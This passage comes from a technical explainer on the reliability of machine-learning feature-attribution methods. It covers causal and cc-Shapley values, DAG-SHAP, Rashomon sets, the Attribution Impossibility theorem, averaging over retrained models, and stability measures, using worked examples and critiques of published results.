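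2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate how strongly each variable affects the ones it points to. If several graphs fit the data, it produces a set of possible effects, and the method uses their average.
3. To compute v(S), the method draws the unknown features in causal order, each from a normal distribution centered on the value that its causes predict.
4. It multiplies each feature's contributions by the feature's share of the total estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

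The multiplication in step 4 guarantees that a feature with no causal path to the outcome gets a score of zero. Ordinary causal Shapley values do not include this multiplication.

The first test used simulated lung cancer data with 800 training cases. Smoking and stress both increased cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee had no effect on cancer. The PC algorithm recovered this graph. The researchers treated ordinary SHAP values computed without coffee as the correct scores, which were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress. Causal SHAP gave 5.35 for smoking, 0.26 for stress and 0 for coffee. Kernel SHAP, which uses marginal replacement, gave 3.24, 0.36 and 1.95 respectively.

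The zero for coffee correctly reflects that coffee does not cause cancer, but it probably misrepresents how the model uses coffee. Marginal replacement gives no credit to a feature that a model ignores, so the 1.95 suggests that this model did use coffee, which an auditor would want to know.

Causal SHAP was less accurate in the second simulation, on heart disease. It gave diet and sleep scores of 0.24 and 2.24, while the correct scores were 0.55 and 3.64. It still came closer than the other methods overall. The comparison excluded body mass index, the direct cause of the disease in this simulation, because its correct score was hard to interpret.

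Causal SHAP was also tested on two medical data sets whose true causal graphs are unknown. Each test added features to a random forest in order of importance and measured the AUROC at each step, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random person without it. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best competing method scored 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences are not evidence that the causal graph helped. Features that predict well also do well on this test, whether or not they are causes.

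The running example shows what a mistake in the graph does to this method. If X1 causes X2, the total effects of X1, X2 and X3 on Y are 1.9, 1 and 1. Multiplying the causal values by these effects and rescaling gives the first row of this table. The second row uses the reversed arrow:

| Arrow in the graph | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From X1 to X2 | 1.81 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| From X2 to X1 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.79 |

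Reversing the arrow changes the score of X1 by 1.2, compared with 0.675 for ordinary causal values. It even changes the score of X3, which is independent of both other features.

A missing link can do more damage. The PC algorithm decides whether X2 affects Y by testing whether the two are still associated among cases with similar values of X1. Such cases differ little in X2, so the remaining association is weak. With 50 cases, a test at the usual 5% level would miss it nearly half the time, and the algorithm would then remove the link between X2 and Y. If the arrow between the features ran from X1 to X2, this would leave no path from X2 to Y. X2 would get a score of zero, although model A adds x2 to every prediction.

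The PC algorithm also assumes there are no hidden causes. The researchers plan to replace it with an algorithm that allows them, and to combine results from several possible graphs. Until then, an analyst can at least compute the values for each plausible graph and report the range.

### When the outcome causes the features

The graphs so far have arrows from the features to the outcome. In medical diagnosis the arrows often run the other way, because the disease causes the test results that a model uses to detect it. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

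G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25 and has nothing to do with diabetes.

The best model for predicting diabetes (Y) from the reading (G) and the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast (C) corrects the reading for breakfast. For a patient with a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if they ate only 20 units of carbohydrate. It is close to zero if they ate 100 units, because breakfast alone explains the reading. Among patients with the same reading, more carbohydrate therefore goes with less diabetes, although the two are unrelated in patients as a whole. G is a *collider* because the arrows from C and Y both point to it, and the resulting association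 is called *collider bias*.

Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for a model trained on such data and found that high carbohydrate intake got negative scores. For example, the prediction for the patient with a breakfast of 100 and a reading of 125 is almost 0, and the average prediction is 0.15, so the credits have to add up to −0.15. If C comes first, setting it to 100 also raises the reading by the amount that the model subtracts, so the average prediction stays at 0.15 and C contributes nothing. If G comes first, setting the reading to 125 while breakfasts vary as usual gives an average prediction of about 0.22. Setting C to 100 then reduces this almost to 0, so C contributes −0.22. C's score is the average of the two contributions, −0.11.

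This score describes the model correctly, because the predicted probability falls if somebody enters a higher C and leaves G unchanged. A doctor checking that the model allows for breakfast should welcome a negative score.

The score of −0.11 is wrong as a statement about diabetes, since a large breakfast doesn't protect anybody from the disease. It also doesn't describe how real breakfasts affect the model's output, because that effect is zero on average. The whole score comes from the ordering in which the reading is fixed before the patient eats. Asymmetric causal values leave out that ordering and give C a score of zero.

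Other versions of the Shapley value give different credits for the same patient:

| Version | What it explains | Carbohydrate | Glucose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The model's output | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Asymmetric causal | The model's output | 0 | −0.15 |
| do-Shapley | What caused the outcome | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | What a feature reveals about the outcome | 0 | −0.11 |

The do-Shapley values are both zero because neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes. These values are correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is useful for the diagnosis.

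Martin and Haufe designed *cc-Shapley values* (for "causal context") for this purpose. These values treat the feature of interest as observed and the other features as set by intervention. The importance of feature Xj when the features in S are known is

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and the usual Shapley weights average this over all sets S. Setting the glucose reading cuts its link to diabetes, so carbohydrate reveals nothing about Y and gets zero. Breakfast still counts, but toward the score of the glucose reading, which is more informative once the analyst knows what the patient ate. The price is that the credits no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. In the table they add up to −0.11 instead of −0.15.

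Scoring each feature on its own would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that are informative only in combination, such as the two coins.

In simulated patients, body mass index raised the risk of diabetes and, together with the disease, raised two blood sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley values gave it the expected positive score. In real data on eight proteins, cc-Shapley changed the scores of the protein PKC from mixed or negative to slightly positive, which matched PKC's association with the target protein when considered alone. This result is only suggestive because nobody knows the correct scores for the proteins. cc-Shapley also requires a known causal graph without hidden causes, so a wrong graph can make its scores misleading too.

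### Setting arrows instead of features

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that causal Shapley values give an effect some of the credit that belongs to its cause. In their example, the output is the larger of X1 and X2, and X2 is X1 plus a random amount between 0 and 1. They explain the case X1 = 1, X2 = 2, starting from an output of 0. If X1 is set first, X2 averages 1.5, so X1 contributes 1.5 and X2 the remaining 0.5. If X2 is set first, it contributes 2 and X1 contributes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives causal Shapley values of 0.75 for X1 and 1.25 for X2, although half of X2's value came from X1.

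*DAG-SHAP* explains the model's output by setting one arrow at a time. In the example, X1 has an arrow to X2 and another to the output. When only the arrow to X2 is set, X2 responds to X1 = 1 while the model still receives random values for X1. The method averages over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows, so X1 gets 1.5 and X2 gets 0.5.

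Model A only adds up its features, so the order of the arrows doesn't matter. DAG-SHAP therefore gives the same values as the asymmetric method (1.9, −0.4 and 1), and reversing the arrow changes the first two just as much, to 0.55 and 0.95. In the two-coin example, adding an arrow of zero strength changes the DAG-SHAP values from ¼ and ¼ to ⅙ and ⅓. This is a smaller change than under the asymmetric method, because the first coin can still get credit after the second one is known.

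Sun and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with four features, on census data with a yes-or-no income variable, and on a set of US wage data. This table gives each method's average distance from a benchmark, using neural networks as the models:

| Method | Simulated data | Census data | Wage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
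| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came closest with boosted trees. The researchers repeated the sampling to estimate each method's random error, and DAG-SHAP still had the smallest error after they subtracted that estimate.

This result is much less impressive because the benchmark follows nearly the same rule as DAG-SHAP. The benchmark splits each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computes asymmetric causal values for the copies, and adds up those values. When every copy has a single arrow, setting a copy is the same as setting its arrow. The experiments show that the software works as intended, but not that this is the right way to divide credit.

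The benchmark also uses the same graph as DAG-SHAP, so the comparison can't show what a wrong graph would do. DAG-SHAP needs an arrow for every direct influence between features and can't represent mutual influence. An analyst would have to guess the arrows between features such as the bike rental data's weather variables, whose relations Heskes and colleagues didn't know how to draw.

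## Would the explanation survive retraining or a new sample?

The explanation of a single feature with a close substitute often would not survive, but the explanation of the pair or group as a whole usually would. In the running example, training could have returned f = 2·x1 + x3 instead of model A with little loss of accuracy. The permutation score of X1 would then be 7.6 instead of 2. If training had put the weight on X2, X1 would score 0. Shuffling X1 and X2 together gives 7.6 for all three models.

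### Five sources of change

Two analysts who apply the same method to the same problem can get different explanations for any of five reasons. They may draw different shuffles or random samples while computing the explanation. They may evaluate the model on different cases, retrain it with another random seed, or train it on different data. They may make different assumptions, such as how to cluster the features or which way a causal arrow points.

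Spending more computing time on extra shuffles reduces only the noise from shuffling. If an analyst scores X1 in model A on 300 test cases with one shuffle, shuffling alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.16. Averaging 30 shuffles reduces this to 0.03. The score still varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 from one sample of 300 test cases to another, however many shuffles the analyst averages.

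Shapley software has sampling noise too, because it usually fills in missing features from a random sample of background rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan applicant. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons for the refusal. A second run on the same model gave savings, checking account and credit history.

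Hwang and colleagues gave model training and the draw of 100 background rows separate random seeds and varied one seed at a time. On their two small data sets (392 and 988 cases), retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing new background rows did, but on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each) it changed them less. Presumably the model varies less between retrainings when the training set is large, while a sample of 100 background rows is just as noisy.

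Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran a similar check on a breast cancer data set with 569 cases and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its two features swapped places in the importance ranking in more than 10% of comparisons. When they explained a single neural network 20 times, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. When they trained 20 networks instead, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

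They also trained 50 boosted-tree models. When each model had its own training-test split, 162 pairs were unstable, compared with 102 when all 50 shared one split and only the seed varied. The researchers attribute the difference to the test cases, but the new splits also changed the training cases, so the difference reflects both.

A fixed seed can make an explanation look more dependable than it is. Boosted trees that don't sample rows or columns at random are identical in every run, whatever the seed, and so are their explanations. Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and turned off random row sampling, but still found 45 unstable pairs when they trained each model on a different 80% of the cases. Neural networks have further sources of randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the effects of these sources, and cites earlier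 evidence that the initial weights and the order of the training cases can change SHAP explanations.

Each method averages over some of these sources and holds the others fixed:

| Method | Averages over | Holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of one model | Shuffles, test cases | The model and its training data |
| Permutation importance with retraining | Shuffles, test sets, models, overlapping training sets | The training procedure |
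| Stability selection | Half-samples of one data set | The selection procedure, its settings, any clusters |
| Marginal and conditional Shapley values | Orders of the features, draws of the missing ones | The model, the background data |
| Causal Shapley values | Orders of the features, draws of the missing ones | The model, the causal graph |

The second row is an option in the software by Burk and colleagues. If the analyst supplies an untrained model and a resampling plan, the software trains a new model in each round and averages the scores. The spread of the scores then includes the effect of retraining. The usual standard error would still be too small because the training sets overlap, so the package includes a correction. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* points out that an analyst who draws conclusions about the world from one model, without retraining,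 understates the uncertainty.

None of the five methods averages over the assumptions in the table's last column, so an analyst has to vary them by hand, for example by recomputing causal Shapley values under each plausible graph.

### Three models for the same data

Let model B be f = 2·x1 + x3 and model C be f = 2·x2 + x3. Because X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, doubling one is a good substitute for adding the other. The permutation scores are:

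| Model | Squared error | R² | X1 | X2 | X3 | X1 and X2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 + x2 + x3 | 1 | 0.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| B: 2·x1 + x3 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 7.6 | 0 | 2 | 7.6 |
| C: 2·x2 + x3 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0 | 7.6 | 2 | 7.6 |

Each score is correct for its model, but it would be wrong to conclude from model C that X1 doesn't matter for Y, or from model B that X1 matters almost four times as much as X3. The joint score doesn't have this problem, because all three models use about the same information from the pair.

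Conditional shuffling reduces the differences between the models but doesn't remove them. X1 still scores 0.38 in model A, 0.76 in B and 0 in C. Refitting importance can be negative. A model trained without X1 has an error of 1.19, so if training with all the features had produced model B, leaving X1 out would seem to reduce the error by 0.01.

The models also give different predictions for the same person. For x = (1, 0.5, 1) they predict 2.5, 3 and 2, so a bank that refuses everyone with a prediction above 2.7 would refuse this person only under model B.

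For Shapley values, a global score needs some measure of how large a feature's credits typically are. This table uses their standard deviation over the data. Software more often averages the absolute values, which here would multiply every number by 0.8 and leave the rankings unchanged. Each cell gives X1 and then X2:

| Kind of Shapley value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
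| Conditional | 1.06, 1.06 | 1.25, 0.90 | 0.90, 1.25 |
| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | 1.45, 0.63 | 2, 0 | 0.90, 1.25 |
| Asymmetric causal, if X1 causes X2 | 1.90, 0.44 | 2, 0 | 1.80, 0.87 |

Marginal values follow the coefficients, so they change as much as the model does. Conditional values change much less. They also assign importance to features that the model ignores, so X1 scores 0.90 even in model C.

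The causal value of X1 counts its direct effect fully but its indirect effect only half. When weight moves from x2 to x1, an indirect effect of X1 becomes a direct one, so its causal value rises from 0.90 in model C to 2 in model B. If a hidden factor caused the correlation, causal values would equal marginal ones and range from 0 to 2.

For X1, asymmetric causal values vary the least, from 1.80 to 2. X1 comes before X2 in every order, so it gets credit for everything it predicts about the pair's contribution, whichever of the two the model uses. This stability comes from the graph, not the data. If the arrow were mistakenly reversed, X2 would get the stable high score instead, and retraining the model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

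Whether training would return something like B or C depends on the procedure and the data. With 2,000 cases, least squares gives X1 and X2 coefficients that typically differ by about 0.1, such as 1.05 and 0.95. With 500 cases and a correlation of 0.999, the typical difference grows to 2, as in model B. A procedure that picks one of two similar features, such as forward selection, produces models like B and C at any sample size.

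### The range over all good models

Fisher and colleagues proposed looking at every good model instead of only the one that training returned. They choose a reference model and an allowance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains the models whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's, and a feature's *model class reliance* is its lowest and highest importance in this set. The reference model doesn't need to come from machine learning, and could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is.

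Consider­ing all linear models whose squared error is at most 0.2 higher than model A's, models B and C barely qualify. Across this set, the permutation scores of X1 and X2 each range from about 0 to 7.6, and that of X3 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so we can't tell from the data whether X1 matters more than X3. The joint score of X1 and X2 ranges from 5.9 to 9.3, so every model in the set relies more on the pair than on X3.

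The separate ranges hide that X1 can score 0 only if X2 scores high. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by representing each model as one point, with its score for each feature as a coordinate. For X1 and X2, model A is the point (2, 2), model B is (7.6, 0) and model C is (0, 7.6). Models B and C show that either feature can replace the other, and the lack of points near (0, 0) shows that every good model uses at least one of them.

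The Rashomon set also depends on the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (*The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, 2023) drew 500 new samples, with replacement, from a benchmark data set of 124 cases. The number of good models ranged from ten to more than 10,000 across samples. In one sample, the importance of the second feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them didn't rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them relied on it.

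Their remedy is to average over the models and the samples together:

1. Draw many new data sets from the original one, with replacement.
2. For each of them, find all the models in the Rashomon set.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models, which gives a distribution of scores.
4. Average the distributions over the data sets.

The result shows how common each level of importance is, which is more informative than a range. Any global importance score works in step 3. Step 2 is the difficult part, because researchers can list all good models only for simple model types, such as small decision trees. Every model in a Rashomon set also counts equally, including models that no ordinary training procedure would return.

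### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues, in May 2026, turned the disagreement between good models into a theorem about rankings. They start from any global score, such as the average absolute Shapley value, and define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's score for it is higher.
- A ranking is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could return.
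- A ranking is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

The theorem applies when a group of correlated features has the *Rashomon property*, meaning that for any two of them there are models that score them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. With models B and C and marginal Shapley values, the proof is:

1. Model B scores X1 above X2, and model C scores X2 above X1.
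2. A complete ranking has to place one of them first. Suppose it is X1.
3. A stable ranking then places X1 first for model C as well.
4. A ranking that is faithful to model C has to place X2 first, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking places X2 first, the same contradiction arises with model B.

The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They note that the proof is very short because the Rashomon property already contains the conflict. An analyst can keep faithfulness and completeness by ranking the features of one model and accepting that the ranking may change after retraining, or keep stability and report some features as tied.

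### Does the theorem describe real models?

The proof assumes that models with opposite rankings exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they always do if the outcome depends on two features in the same way. Swapping the two features' roles in a good model gives an equally good model with the opposite ranking, as models B and C illustrate. This fails for a model that scores both features equally, such as model A, which the swap leaves unchanged. The paper argues that training almost never produces an exact tie, but acknowledges that this argument is informal.

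It is still plausible, since real coefficients are never exactly equal. But the theorem covers only the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Least squares on samples of 2,000 cases would rank X1 first half the time and X2 first the other half, with coefficients such as 1.05 and 0.95. The ranking is a coin flip, but an analyst who reports the scores themselves would hardly mislead anybody.

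The size of the gap between the scores therefore matters more than whether they swap order. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive that the model uses the feature it picked first 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the others in the group, or 5.26 times as often at a correlation of 0.9. The ratios they measured at this correlation were between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. A corrected formula with a fitted constant works well for trees with a single split, where it predicts a ratio of about 1.95 and the measured ratio was 1.99. They didn't report a fit for trees of depth 10. Applying these ratios to Shapley values requires that the values be proportional to use counts, which held only roughly.

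They also state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature of a correlated group at any correlation above zero, which would make the ratio infinite. The running example contradicts this, because the lasso gives X1 and X2 equal coefficients of about 0.74 at λ = 0.5. They expect, but did not test, that the ratio for random forests approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because the trees don't depend on each other.

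When two features have clearly different effects, their ranking is stable even if they are correlated. On the breast cancer data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped ranks in only 2% of comparisons. On the LendingClub data, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 to 0.86, and none was unstable.

The paper gives conflicting results on how much two features' effects must differ for their ranking to be stable at a correlation of 0.9. In one table, features whose coefficients differ by 0.2 swap places in 48% of comparisons, and the swaps stop only at a difference of 1. In a second table with finer steps, the swaps have already stopped at 0.2. The researchers conclude from the first table that the effects must differ by nearly a factor of two, and from the second that the change from unstable to stable is sharp. They don't explain the discrepancy, so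 neither threshold is a safe guide.

The researchers conclude from the second table that switching to another kind of Shapley value doesn't help, since SHAP's "interventional" values became stable at the same point as the default ones. The interventional option uses marginal replacement, so the experiment didn't test causal or conditional Shapley values. They also caution that the result is evidence only about the software.

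In the running example, if X1 causes X2, causal Shapley values rank X1 first in models A and B and X2 first in model C, so the theorem applies to these three models. But X2 overtakes X1 only if its coefficient is more than about 5.7 times as large as X1's. Least squares on 2,000 cases would almost never return such a model, so the ranking would be the same in almost every run. Asymmetric causal values rank X1 first in every linear model in the Rashomon set described above, including these three, so their ranking of the two features is faithful, stable and complete if the analyst's graph is right.

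### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets, and compared how the models ranked pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if at least one pair was ranked one way in three or more models and the other way in the rest. By this measure, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others.

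They call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss a pair that swaps about 10% of the time. But 20 models can also flag pairs that rarely swap. A pair that swaps only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of being flagged, so a data set with 100 such pairs would almost certainly have at least one flagged. One flagged pair is enough for the data set to count toward the 68%, even if neither feature matters much to the predictions. The survey is good evidence that swaps are common in data sets with many features, but it doesn't show how often they affect the features readers care about.

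The paper's leading example is a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85. According to the introduction, SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons, so the reasons given would depend on the random seed. But when the researchers simulated such data with a correlation of 0.99, the two features swapped places in only 8% of comparisons.

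A different simulation gives better evidence that retraining can change an explanation. It had five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with a correlation of 0.7. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal changed depending on which of 25 retrained models was used to explain the decision. This is a high rate for ordinary correlations, and it affects the explanation that applicants receive.

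### Averaging over retrained models

DASH trains many models independently, computes each model's average absolute Shapley values, and averages these over the models. The idea is that a model's preference for one of two similar features is an accident of training, so averaging over independently trained models cancels it out.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, explain why boosted trees need this more than forests do. If the first tree uses salary instead of yearly income, it removes part of the signal that both carry, and the errors that remain for the next tree slightly favor salary again. Adding trees to the same model makes this worse. In their simulation with five equally important features, the top feature's share of the importance kept growing with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged independent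 models with the same total number of trees.

The same paper compares how consistent the rankings were from run to run, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. At a correlation of 0.9, the single most accurate model scored 0.958 and one very large model scored 0.938. DASH, which deliberately varies the settings of its models, scored 0.977, and averaging models retrained with different seeds scored 0.978. On the breast cancer data, DASH raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925, and plain averaging reached about 0.86. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having independent models, which any analyst can train without special software.

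The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the average difference between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of this difference across models, bringing the swaps down to 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. Two of the breast cancer features, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and average scores of 0.940 and 0.901. Their Δ is about 0.15 times σ, so the formula gives 120 models. The researchers report no swaps at all with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so presumably every average of 50 was the same average. With 25 models, the two features still swapped places in 30% of comparisons.

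If two features are equally important, Δ is zero. Adding models brings their averages closer together, but which one is larger remains a matter of chance, however many models are used. An analyst therefore has to decide when to call two features tied. Caraker and colleagues suggest dividing the average difference by its standard error and declaring a tie if the result is below 1.96. For the perimeter and the area, with 25 models, the result would be about 0.75, so they would count as tied. With several hundred models, the same small difference would probably exceed 1.96, so a tie partly reflects how many models the analyst trained.

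*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the models' predictions and explaining the combined model, rather than averaging the importance scores of separate models. Averaging scores cancels random variation, but each score still describes a model with its own errors. A combined model is usually more accurate, so its score should be closer to that of the true relationship. The paper proves that, for flexible models, the model's excess error is the main source of error in the importance score. It also confirms the advantage of combining models on standard simulations and on protein data from the UK Biobank.

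Averaging the permutation scores of models B and C gives X1 and X2 3.8 each. Averaging the models' predictions instead gives (2·x1 + x3 + 2·x2 + x3)/2 = x1 + x2 + x3, which is model A, where X1 and X2 score 2 each. This combined model has an error of 1, compared with 1.2 for B and C. In this case, averaging the predictions recovers the true relationship, while averaging the scores gives X1 and X2 almost twice their correct scores.

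Because of linearity, averaging several models' local marginal Shapley values gives the same result as computing them for the averaged model, as long as the analyst keeps the signs and uses the same background data. For the case x = (1, 0.5, 1), model B gives credits of 2, 0 and 1 and model C gives 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 1, 0.5 and 1, the same as for model A. The two results differ once the analyst takes absolute values, as DASH does in the impossibility paper.

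Caraker and colleagues present their results as a challenge to explaining a single combined model, because their very large model had the least consistent rankings. But that model was one long chain of dependent trees, whereas Paillard and colleagues recommend combining separately trained models. DASH also works because its models are trained independently.

Averaging has a drawback for someone who wants to know about one particular model. Suppose the bank uses model B to decide on loans. An average over retrained models would give substantial credit to X2, which model B never uses. Caraker and colleagues stress that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, but this also means that DASH doesn't describe it. They advise anyone debugging a deployed model to report that model's own Shapley values with a warning that the order of the correlated features is unstable. The same advice seems right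 when an applicant asks why this model refused them.

### Measuring stability when features can replace each other

Measures of stability can mislead too. The simplest way to compare two lists of selected features is to count how many they share. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) showed that such measures systematically underestimate stability when features are correlated, and proposed one that accounts for the correlations. In the running example, forward selection picks X1 and X3 from some half-samples and X2 and X3 from others. These lists share only one of their two features, which suggests poor stability, but a model built from either list predicts almost equally well.

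Zhang and colleagues' similarity measure adds up how much of each list the other can reproduce. X3 counts fully, and X1 explains 81% of the variance of X2, so the two lists score 1.81 out of 2. Their example is two pairs of genes linked to the course of breast cancer. The pairs share no genes, but each gene in one has a partner in the other with a correlation of at least 0.97.

However, correlated features may play very different roles in two models. One model might rely heavily on salary while the other uses yearly income only for a minor correction. *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* (Hamer and Dupont, 2021) therefore bases its stability index on how much the features contribute to the predictions. The index matches the features of one model with those of the other so that matched features share as much of their contribution as possible. In tests on simulated data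 and on gene and protein measurements, it gave more robust estimates than earlier measures, including ones that allow for correlation.

A high score on these indices means the lists carry the same information. That is reassuring if the goal is good prediction, but a biologist can't use the score to decide which of two correlated genes to study in the laboratory.

Importance scores can likewise be compared by size or by rank. Hwang and colleagues found that the ordinary distance between two sets of Shapley values was often small even when the top features, including the first, had changed. They recommend rank-based measures because people mostly read explanations as ranked lists. But it helps to look at size as well, because a rank-based measure counts a swap between features scoring 1.05 and 0.95 as much as one between features scoring 2 and 0.

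*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes the index 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change. The index is computed separately for noise in the inputs, redundant features, retrained models and shifts in the data, which helps to locate a problem. It can depend on the units, though. When the model changes from A to B, the marginal credits for the running case go from (1, 0.5, 1) to (2, 0, 1), a Euclidean distance of 1.12, so the index is 0.47. If Y were in cents instead of dollars, the same change would make the index less than 0.01.
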